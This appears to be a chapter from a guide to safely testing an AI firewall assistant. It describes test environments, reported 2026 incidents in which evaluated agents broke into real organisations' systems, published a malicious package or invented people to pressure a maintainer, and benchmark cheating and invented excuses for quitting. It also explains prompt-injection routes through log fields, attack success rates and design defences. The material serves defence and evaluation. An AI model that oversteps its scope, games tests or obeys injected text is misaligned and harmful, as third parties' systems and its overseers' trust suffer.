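Invented logs can show whether the firewall assistant recognises a past attack. To find out whether it can stop one in progress, the company needs a system that an attacker can break into. A vulnerable target is a system with known security flaws. Testers use it to see whether an agent can find, exploit or repair those flaws. The company could put one behind the test firewall, attack it with a script and watch how the assistant responds.

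These targets need careful design even though they contain nothing of value. In 2026, agents from Anthropic and Meta that were told to attack invented targets broke into real organisations' systems instead, in large part because of faults in the tests.

### Four kinds of target

| Target | Known example | What it can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice application | OWASP Juice Shop, an imitation online shop | Whether an agent finds or repairs common flaws | A model may have memorised the solutions |
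| Capture-the-flag task | Cybench, a set of 40 tasks | Whether an agent can reach one defined goal | Each task covers a small part of a real attack |
| Cyber range | The Last Ones, from AISI | How far an agent gets through a long attack | Usually nobody defends the network |
| Honeypot | Cowrie, an imitation server | Whether a visitor goes where it has no reason to go | Shows conduct rather than skill |

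People learn about security by attacking practice applications. One of these, Juice Shop, keeps a scoreboard of the flaws its user has exploited. Its solutions are public, so a model may score well only because it has read them. Public solutions matter less for the firewall assistant, which has to stop the attack rather than solve the application.

In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a secret called the flag on a machine, and the agent must break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its security tests in February 2025 with Cybench.

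A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines. AISI builds ranges in which an agent has to exploit a series of weaknesses in order. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting steps shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would miss. An agent also has to be reliable to complete a long chain. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent that got through each one 90% of the time would complete the range in about 3% of attempts (0.9³²). At 99% per step, it would complete the range in about 72% of attempts.

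A honeypot is a fake system with no legitimate users, so anyone who connects is either there by mistake or intruding. Cowrie, for example, imitates a server that accepts remote logins, and it records what visitors type. Testers can put a honeypot just outside an agent's assigned scope to see whether the agent strays, though an agent that recognises the fake may avoid it.

### Planted flaws and hardened networks

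The designers of The Last Ones chose its weaknesses and how each would lead to the next. This makes the range easy to score, but it tests only whether a model can find what the designers had thought of. Zero Energy, a newer range, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

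*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Each model started on a machine with no login to the company's systems and had to gain administrator control of the research network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

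Success on such a range is better evidence of ability than success against planted flaws, because the model has to find an attack route that nobody planned. Failure is weaker evidence, because if no model had solved Zero Energy, AISI could not have told from the results alone whether the models were too weak or the network could not be breached.

The same doubt applies to FrontierCyber, a set of tests that use real software and hardware. It comes from Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any task in the top category, "Elite". Designers' difficulty ratings are also only a rough guide, since GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks but 30% of the medium ones.

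A hardened range can have accidental flaws too. An error in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also turned off one group of Windows protections that worked badly inside nested virtual machines. No person or AI responded to signs of an attack, so the results show that the models can break into a small, well-protected network, but not how they would do against defenders.

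An attack on a planted flaw is often useless elsewhere, but one that works on carefully configured commercial software may also work on other organisations' networks. Testers who use such software therefore have to guard the records of successful runs and report any new flaws to its makers.

Tests of the firewall assistant should start with planted flaws, because the company wants to compare versions and needs to know what each should have done. A hardened network is more useful for testing the sandbox itself, where the aim is to find ways out that nobody planned.

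### An answer that the agent can reach

A test needs a known correct answer and scoring that can distinguish it from a lucky or dishonest one. In ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must turn the flaw into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes two checks. The software creates a new flag for each target, so the agent can't pass with a memorised one. A second AI agent then reads the record of the run to check that the first used the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

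Such checks are worthwhile. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its tests of cybersecurity ability.

In CyberGym, a related benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce a flaw, and the result can be scored automatically. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that the agent submits an input, which software runs on both the vulnerable program and a repaired version. The paper counts the task as solved only if the input crashes the vulnerable program and not the repaired one. An input that crashes both has probably exposed some other fault.

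The firewall assistant also needs two checks. After it acts, the scripted attack should fail, and a simulated customer should still be able to buy something. Without the second check, an assistant could pass by blocking all traffic.

The company also has to prove that the task is solvable. Some of ExploitGym's tasks came from a collection of flaws that people had already exploited. Others came with only an input that triggered the flaw, which doesn't prove that anyone can use the flaw in an attack. Protections such as randomised memory addresses may make an otherwise solvable task impossible, so the company has to prove that the task is solvable under the exact settings of the test.

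OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on their improvised message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is strong evidence that agents looked for outside help mainly when they were stuck. It doesn't show that all 198 tasks are impossible, because a task that a model solves 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of remaining unsolved after 20 attempts. Run length may also explain part of the pattern, since OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Unsolvable tasks also distort the score. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect agent would get only 78%.

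One remedy is to analyse only the tasks that somebody has solved. *CyberBinGym* (2026) does this for 22 tasks that at least one of three agents had exploited. On those tasks, Codex got no further than crashing the program in 2 cases, Claude in 13 and Kimi in 17. This method separates failures caused by the agent from failures caused by the task, but it favours the agent that solved the most tasks, because that agent's successes largely determine which tasks count. A better method is to have a person or a script solve each task in the same environment before any agent tries it.

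### Scope, resets and reserved names

The scope of a test is the set of systems that the agent has permission to attack or change. Let S be the scope, R the agent's reach and D the set of expendable resources. A sound test has

S ⊆ R ⊆ D

The agent can't do its task if it can't reach something essential that it has permission to use. It can do real damage if it can reach anything that isn't disposable. A honeypot should be something the agent can reach but has no permission to touch, and where it can do no harm.

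The tester should state the scope in the prompt so that the agent doesn't have to guess which of the systems it finds belong to the exercise. The tester should also enforce the outer boundary with network controls, because a prompt alone doesn't block access to outside systems.

The target also needs a reset between runs, or one agent may benefit from access that the previous one left open. ExploitGym lets the agent ask for a reset during a run, which helps if an experiment has crashed the target.

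Internet standards set aside names as well as addresses, so a test doesn't have to use one that belongs to somebody:

| Reserved item | Intended use | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Names ending in .test | Testing | They work only if the tester runs a name server for them |
| Names ending in .example | Documentation and examples | The name "example" under .com is reserved too, but leads to a real website |
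| Names ending in .invalid | Names that should never work | Unsuitable for a target that the agent has to find |
| 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, and two similar ranges | Addresses in documentation | Well suited to invented logs |
| 198.18.0.0 to 198.19.255.255 | Performance tests of network equipment | The tester still has to keep the traffic inside |

Private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, don't lead to public websites, but they still carry some risk. The company's own offices may use them, so a mistake in the network settings could direct the agent to a colleague's machine.

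Even if an invented company has a reserved domain, an agent might search for the name "Northfield Logistics" instead of its .test address and find a real firm. The tester should check invented names against real companies. Standards don't reserve names for software packages either, so an exercise that mentions an invented package should have its own closed package registry.

### The tests that reached real organisations

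In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six were capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular. The prompts described the environments as simulations with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected to the internet.

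The review missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

| Model | Fault in the test | What the model did | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The invented company's name matched a real domain | Took user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
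| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a package that did not exist in the real public registry | Published a malicious package, which 15 real systems ran | Kept calling the internet a simulation |
| Internal research model | The target shut down after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a company's application | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for ending the task did not work | Took over an outside machine and read one person's details | Treated the machine as part of the exercise |

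Unlike OpenAI's agents, the Anthropic models didn't have to defeat a barrier to get online, as Axios clarified in a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*.

The tests did not meet several of the design requirements. No prompt stated which systems were in scope, and the network did not enforce a boundary. A closed package registry would have kept the Mythos 5 package from reaching the public. Using a reserved domain and checking the company name would have prevented the coincidence that led Opus 4.7 to a real business. Resets would have helped the early Opus 4.6, which made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. But resets could not have undone changes to the real company's system, where Opus 4.7 found accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left.

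The research model reached the internet through its target machines, which had access that the model was not supposed to have. A simple connection test might have revealed this main fault, but a test from the agent's own machine alone could have missed it. The company should have every machine in the range try to contact an outside server that the company owns, and start the run only if every attempt fails.

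Meta had the same problem with the same supplier. In August 2026 it confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag task. Irregular's spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to CTV News. In total, five models from two developers had reached real systems from Irregular's test environments. A company that uses an outside test environment should check for itself that the environment is isolated.

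### How much the false statement explains

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what Claude had believed and gave less reason for encouragement.

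Researchers restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company. The model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of these replays, so its original decision to back away may have been lucky.

Mythos 5's stated belief fit the evidence poorly. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its actions. In replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention the possibility but did not clearly change what it did. An unambiguous statement that the package registry was real stopped it from publishing there.

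Opus 4.7 generally identified the company as real, and its behaviour depended more on whether it inferred that it had permission. It interacted with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. A record showing an established business made almost no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

These replays suggest that stating the scope would have helped, but they also show why the network has to enforce it. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when its prompt ended with a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. It never stopped without one. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a reminder at the start could have lost its effect long before the end.

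The false statement probably made the attacks more likely, but it doesn't fully explain them. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is probably right, so isolation is the first thing to fix. Once isolation had failed, the models' behaviour determined how much harm followed.

### A legitimate way to stop

When the early Opus 4.6 recognised that it could no longer reach its target, it reasonably used the command for giving up. The command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. Since it could neither reach the target nor end the task, the only place left to look was the open internet.

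The research model's target had also disappeared. In replays, Anthropic told the model it could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, such as a failed environment. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that the target was down. When researchers started the replay from a later point, where the model was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The option to quit seems to work best before the agent has found something else to try.

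*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested the same idea on programming tasks. It changed the software tests to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. When agents could instead flag the task for a person and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. These are old models, but the difference between them is a reason to test whether each new model uses this option rather than assume that it will.

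An agent may give up on a hard task that it could have solved, which would make it look less capable than it is. Zhong and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly on the original, solvable tasks. But among training episodes in which Anthropic flagged Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved an invented excuse for giving up. Testers can ask the agent why it gave up, check the reason, and rerun solvable tasks that it abandoned.

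Scoring matters as well, especially if a developer also uses the tasks for training. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point and stopping earns a points. If cheating earns 1 point with probability c and nothing otherwise, stopping has the higher expected score only when

a > c

If stopping earns an agent nothing, it does better by trying to cheat, even with a 1% chance of success. But giving 0.2 points for stopping on any task would also make stopping the better choice for an agent with a 15% chance of solving a hard task honestly. The developer should therefore give this credit only on tasks it knows are impossible, which is another reason to establish which tasks are solvable.

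Deliberately impossible tasks can be useful in a properly isolated test. Anthropic now includes capture-the-flag tasks that run on a simulated internet and can't be solved within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are uncertain because another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the setting was simulated.

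The firewall assistant should also face some impossible tasks. If a simulated attacker shares an address with the web shop's payment provider, and the firewall can block only by address, any rule that blocks the attacker will also block the provider. The company should count leaving the firewall alone and calling an engineer as the correct response, and check before the run that the command for calling an engineer works.

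## When untrusted content reaches the agent

A server usually records whatever username someone types when trying to log in. Outsiders therefore write part of every real security log that the firewall assistant reads. Untrusted content is any text or file that someone other than the agent's operator could have written. A prompt injection is untrusted content that an agent takes as an instruction. If an attacker enters an instruction to unblock an address as the username, and the assistant follows it, the attacker has changed the firewall without logging in.

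### Injections, jailbreaks, exploits and mistakes

| Failure | Example with the firewall assistant | Who causes it | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A sentence in a log leads the assistant to unblock an attacker | An outsider whose text the agent reads | Limit what the agent can do after reading such text |
| Jailbreak | An employee talks the model into writing malware, against its developer's rules | The user | Better training and filters |
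| Software exploit | A malformed log line makes the search tool run an attacker's code | An outsider who finds a flaw in ordinary code | Repair the code |
| Honest mistake | The assistant misreads a log and blocks the payment provider | Nobody | Testing and narrower permissions |

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules, but in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim. The attacker uses whatever permissions the user gave the agent.

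Some researchers also call prompt injection "direct" when a user types the hostile text into a chat and "indirect" when the text arrives in documents or tool results. The difference matters when reading test results because an agent mostly faces the indirect kind. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct attacks but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

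### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its standing instructions s, the operator's request u and any data d as one sequence of text. It then computes the probability of each possible output y:

p(y | s ∥ u ∥ d)

Here ∥ means that the harness joins the texts end to end. The harness can put markers around the data, and developers train models to give marked text less authority. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and a trained model can still follow instructions in the data, although it is less likely to.

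Databases once had a similar problem. An attacker could type a database command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never runs the contents as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model because it has no separate input for data.

Accurate labels wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because the data an agent reads often contains instructions it should follow. A package's documentation explains how to install it, and a bug report may describe the fix. The agent has to work out which of these its operator would want it to follow.

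*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that read bug reports and proposed repairs to the code. When a report's account of an error didn't match the code, the assistant often relied on the report, even though strangers could write one. An attacker could therefore influence the repair by reporting an invented error.

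Pirch and colleagues tested four personal assistants, and all four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context, the text the model works from at a given moment. The output of one tool could therefore influence how the assistant used the next. Pirch and colleagues recommend treating the model as untrusted, like a computer user who might fall for a scam, and enforcing the important limits outside the model.

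### Routes in, and what survives a reset

A reset restores the agent's machine and ends its conversation, which removes hostile text from the prompt. But the text often remains somewhere the agent will look again.

| Route | Who can write the text | After a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often anyone who comments | The agent can read the page again |
| Code comments and bug reports | Contributors, and sometimes strangers | They return with the next copy of the project |
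| Package documentation | The package's author | It returns whenever the agent installs the package |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | The harness loads them again at the start |
| Log fields | Anyone who can attempt a login or cause an error | They stay in the log store |
| Saved memory | The agent, repeating something it read | It survives if the store is outside the machine |
| Messages from other agents | Agents that may have read hostile text | They survive in any shared store |

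Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they seem to be part of the software. The harness adds them to the prompt before the agent starts work, so the supplier of an outside tool can influence every session. Skills, which are written guides to a task that sometimes include programs, carry a similar risk. Pirch and colleagues report that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

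Hostile text is harder to remove from saved memory than from the other routes. When the agent summarises a long session, the summary may include a hostile sentence that a stranger entered in a failed login. If the agent then saves that part of the summary as a lesson, the sentence becomes a note in the agent's own words, and an engineer who reads it later can't tell that it came from a stranger.

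The company can have the harness record what the agent had read when it wrote each note. If engineers later find a hostile log entry, they can delete every note from the sessions in which the agent read it. Without this record, they would have to restore a copy of the memory from before the entry arrived.

The reset may also be incomplete. In a second test, Eykholt and colleagues examined a platform where customers built their own agents. Files remained in the platform's container storage between sessions, so one customer could have found material from another's session or left something for the next customer's agent to read.

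### One hostile log entry

Suppose an outsider tries to log in to the web shop and types a fake note from the company's security staff instead of a username. According to the note, a certain address belongs to an approved scanner and the firewall should let it through. The server rejects the login and records the note.

The next time the assistant searches for failed logins, the harness adds the matching lines to the prompt, including this one. The model may ignore the sentence, report it as an attack, or return a request to allow the address. The harness can't distinguish that request from a legitimate one, because the assistant has permission to change firewall rules and the request is correctly formatted.

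Getting text into a log takes little skill because, as *LogJack* (2026) points out, software typically records a user's input along with the error message when that input causes an error. The study tested 42 hostile entries, written for five kinds of cloud log, against filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source one. The log formatting defeated every filter that checked incoming text.

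An attacker may also benefit without changing the firewall. In the experiments in *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), hostile log text corrupted a model's summaries much more easily than its classifications or recommended responses. An assistant that resists an order to unblock an address might therefore still leave the attacker out of its report to the staff. Direct orders to override earlier instructions did not work, while text that gave the model a different role was the strongest attack on classification.

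What the entry can achieve depends on where the assistant is running:

| | Sealed sandbox | Same machine with open internet access | Production credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Entries that testers planted, or text in a package | The same, plus any web page | Text from anyone who attempts a login |
| Something worth taking or changing | Nothing | Other people's systems | The live firewall and real logs |
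| A way to act | Rules on the test firewall | Traffic to any public address | Rules on the live firewall |
| Worst likely result | A bad rule that a reset removes | An attack on a stranger's server | An open route into the company, or a web shop that nobody can reach |

If the assistant had internet access, it could also fetch further instructions, so the attacker would not have to fit the whole plan into a username. A single bad request made with the production credential would be enough to harm the real system.

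### Three conditions for harm

In each column of that table, serious harm requires untrusted content, something worth taking or changing, and a way to act on it. In June 2025, Willison described a version of this that he called the "lethal trifecta", which combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An agent with all three can leak the data, and removing any one prevents this kind of theft.

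Willison's version covers theft but not sabotage. The assistant could open the live firewall to an attacker without sending any data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, is broader. It says that within a session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

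If the agent needs all three, Meta wants a person to supervise it.

This approach is useful because a designer can check the conditions without predicting what an attacker will write. A sandbox removes the second condition, access to a sensitive system, because everything the agent can reach is expendable. In production, the firewall assistant necessarily meets all three conditions, since its logs contain outsiders' text, the firewall is a sensitive system, and its job is to change the firewall. Meta's rule would require a person to approve its changes, but the experiments with dangerous commands showed that this is an imperfect safeguard.

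Counting by session can also miss attacks that use memory. Suppose the assistant reads a hostile entry on Monday, when it has no firewall key, and saves a note about an "approved scanner". On Tuesday it has the key but reads only its own notes and a request from an engineer. Neither session appears to meet all three conditions, yet the attacker's text can still influence how the assistant changes the firewall. The company should count a note as untrusted input if the assistant had read any untrusted text before writing it.

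### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But in nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if a judge also found no sign of it in the agent's final reply. The rates therefore leave out many attacks that worked but were visible in that reply. All the models date from 2025.

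More recent figures come from system cards, the reports developers publish about tests of their models. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, and several tests in which an attacker gets many attempts at each scenario. "Safeguards" here means software that checks incoming text for injections and, in the browser test, also checks the agent's actions.

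| Test | Model | Attempts per scenario | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older attacker | Opus 5 | 200 | 2.7% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.4%, 11 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 200 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
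| Coding, stronger attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | Fable 5.1 | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browser | Fable 5.1 | 10 | 2.6%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The two coding rows for Opus 5 cover the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan had trained the newer attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The share of successful attempts rose from 2.7% with the older attacker to 90.9% with the newer one. A low rate can therefore mean either that the model is robust or that the attacker is weak.

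Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it then attacked. A real attacker wouldn't know the company's setup, and repeated attempts would be more likely to attract attention. These differences are a fair reason not to expect a 90% success rate in practice, but they don't justify relying on the 2.7% figure instead, because the older attacker had the same advantage.

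In the stronger coding test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The attacks that did succeed all reached an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter judges that a request may involve hacking. The firewall assistant's ordinary work is about attacks, so it might often trigger the filter and be switched to the older model. The company should check which model answers.

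The number of attempts matters as well. In the example at the start, the monitoring program detected 400 failed logins. If each login carried a hostile username with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is

1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

A model that ignores one sentence will probably ignore a similar one, so real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded. The 33% is therefore probably too high, but an attacker who varies the wording would get closer to it.

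Developers' figures are hard to compare. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single robustness score for GPT-5.5, 0.963, based on attacks OpenAI already knew about. Newer Anthropic models have continued to improve on the company's own tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

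### Defences that scored zero

An adaptive attacker changes the attack to suit the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences had mainly been tested on fixed collections of known attacks.

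Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code's automatic reviewer against prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for this target, and it succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts.

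If the 720 runs had been independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But that limit applies only to attacks like those in the test, and Rehberger's was different. He arranged the material on his web page so that the agent's own reasonable steps in an ordinary task led it to run his code. This is partly an injection and partly a software exploit. A filter for hostile instructions would miss it because the page did not tell the agent to do anything harmful.

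The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is a real improvement, since VentureBeat gives an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards for the earlier Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 failed in all 40 coding scenarios against the stronger attacker, so the headline is right about browsers at most. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

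Developers now train models to find new attacks because fixed tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one such model and reports that OpenAI's latest models had already reached the limit of what common robustness tests can measure. A company testing its own agent should likewise keep writing new hostile entries and put them in the fields that real outsiders can fill in.

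### Separating reading from acting

Training and filters make an injection less likely to succeed. Another approach is to design the agent so that a successful injection can't determine the agent's actions. In 2023 Willison proposed using two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), develops this idea. Suppose an engineer asks the firewall assistant to block the address with the most failed logins:

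1. A planning model sees the engineer's request but no logs. It writes a short program that searches the logs, extracts an address and blocks it.
2. A reading model, which has no tools, takes the log lines and returns an address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks the company's rules before every tool call.

A hostile sentence in the log can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads it. It could still make the reading model return the wrong address. The company could therefore add a rule that the assistant may block only an address that the server itself recorded as the source of the failures, and may never unblock anything because of log text. The interpreter enforces such rules whatever the attacker writes.

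This protection makes the agent somewhat less capable. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

The firewall assistant could lose more capability under this design. Blocking the busiest address is easy to plan in advance, but an investigation is harder to plan because each step depends on what the last one found. An odd login may lead the assistant to the file server's logs, and what it finds there determines the next search. A planning model that never sees these results can only include steps for the findings it predicted.

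A compromise is to let the reading model fill in a short form after each search, with the address, the number of failed logins and one of ten fixed categories. The planning model would see only the form. This would keep an outsider's sentences from reaching the planning model, but it would also lose any detail that doesn't fit the form. The results in *Poisoning the Watchtower* suggest that a fixed category is also safer than a written summary. The reading model could still pick the wrong category and hide an attack, so ordinary software should count the failed logins independently.

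Pirch and colleagues suggest a related design that gives each tool call a fresh context containing only the data it needs. They found no deliberate isolation of this kind in any of the four assistants.

### Outputs that people trust later

A successful injection can matter even during testing, because people usually run an agent to get something they can use outside the sandbox, such as a report, a script or a repair. If everything the agent can reach is expendable and nothing leaves the sandbox, the injection can only spoil a test.

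An agent without access to production can still cause harm there if a person approves its work. Eykholt and colleagues tested a bug-fixing assistant that changed only its own copy of a project and then proposed a repair. An outsider could hide instructions in a bug report so that they didn't appear on the page developers read, while the assistant received the full text. If a developer approved the repair, the attacker's change would enter the real project with the developer's permissions.

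A person can't meaningfully consent to instructions they can't see, although the assistant's development team had argued that a user who sends the assistant a bug report consents to everything it then does. Reading the agent's final message doesn't help much either, because thousands of attacks in the competition worked while the final reply looked normal.

A second agent may not be a reliable check on the first. The AI Now Institute warns that outside code can contain instructions for the agent that is judging whether the code is safe. If the agent reviewing a repair also reads the original bug report, a message hidden in the report could mislead both the reviewer and the agent that wrote the repair. Giving the reviewer only the proposed change and the existing code is better, although the change itself may still contain an attacker's text.

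Engineers can check the firewall assistant's outputs without relying on its explanations. If the report lists an address as belonging to an approved scanner, an engineer should look it up in the company's own list of scanners. If the report includes a count of 400 failed logins, it should also identify the log records so that ordinary software can recount them. Anyone who reviews a proposed rule should be able to see the raw log text it is based on, including characters that a web page would hide.

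If the company uses records of the runs to train or improve a later version, those records are outputs too. A run in which the assistant obeyed a hostile entry and still completed its task might look like a good example. The company should leave runs that contained planted attacks out of this data, unless it has labelled them and checked how the assistant responded.

The tests should score what the assistant writes as well as what it does. If a planted log entry leads it to leave an attacker out of its report, the assistant has failed, even if the test firewall's rules are correct.

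## What a sandbox test shows, and when to grant access

Once the firewall assistant has a long record of clean runs, someone at the company will have to decide whether it may read real logs. The record shows how the assistant behaved in the sandbox, but the company also needs to know how far that behaviour will carry over to the real network.

### Three gaps between test and use

A sandbox test can differ from real use in its environment, in the safeguards around the model, and in what the model believes about its situation. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, stated or acted on, that somebody is testing it. Each difference can bias the result in either direction:

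| Gap | How it can make the agent look too safe | How it can make the agent look too dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic environment | The test lacks the odd records and tempting shortcuts of a real network | The task is impossible, so only misconduct seems to offer a way forward |
| Different safeguards | Testers watch every run, but nobody will watch in production | Testers turn off filters and instructions that production will use |
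| Belief that it is a test | The model thinks somebody is grading its conduct | The model thinks its targets are imaginary, so nobody can get hurt |

The company can't assume that these errors cancel out. A test without filters might exaggerate the danger while the model's suspicions hide some of it, and the company couldn't tell from the final score how large either effect was.

### The AISI incident of July 2026

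Connecting a test to the real internet can make it more realistic. In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and have the same opportunities as a human attacker. It also turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out.

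Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. According to a diagram from AISI's technical report that Willison (2026) reproduces, a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

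AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that some attempts had come close to succeeding, and that vigilant people had stopped them rather than any technical barrier. Willison was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing, and found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that the filters were also off. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

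The overall failure rate was 10/122, or 8.2%, but it varied widely between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

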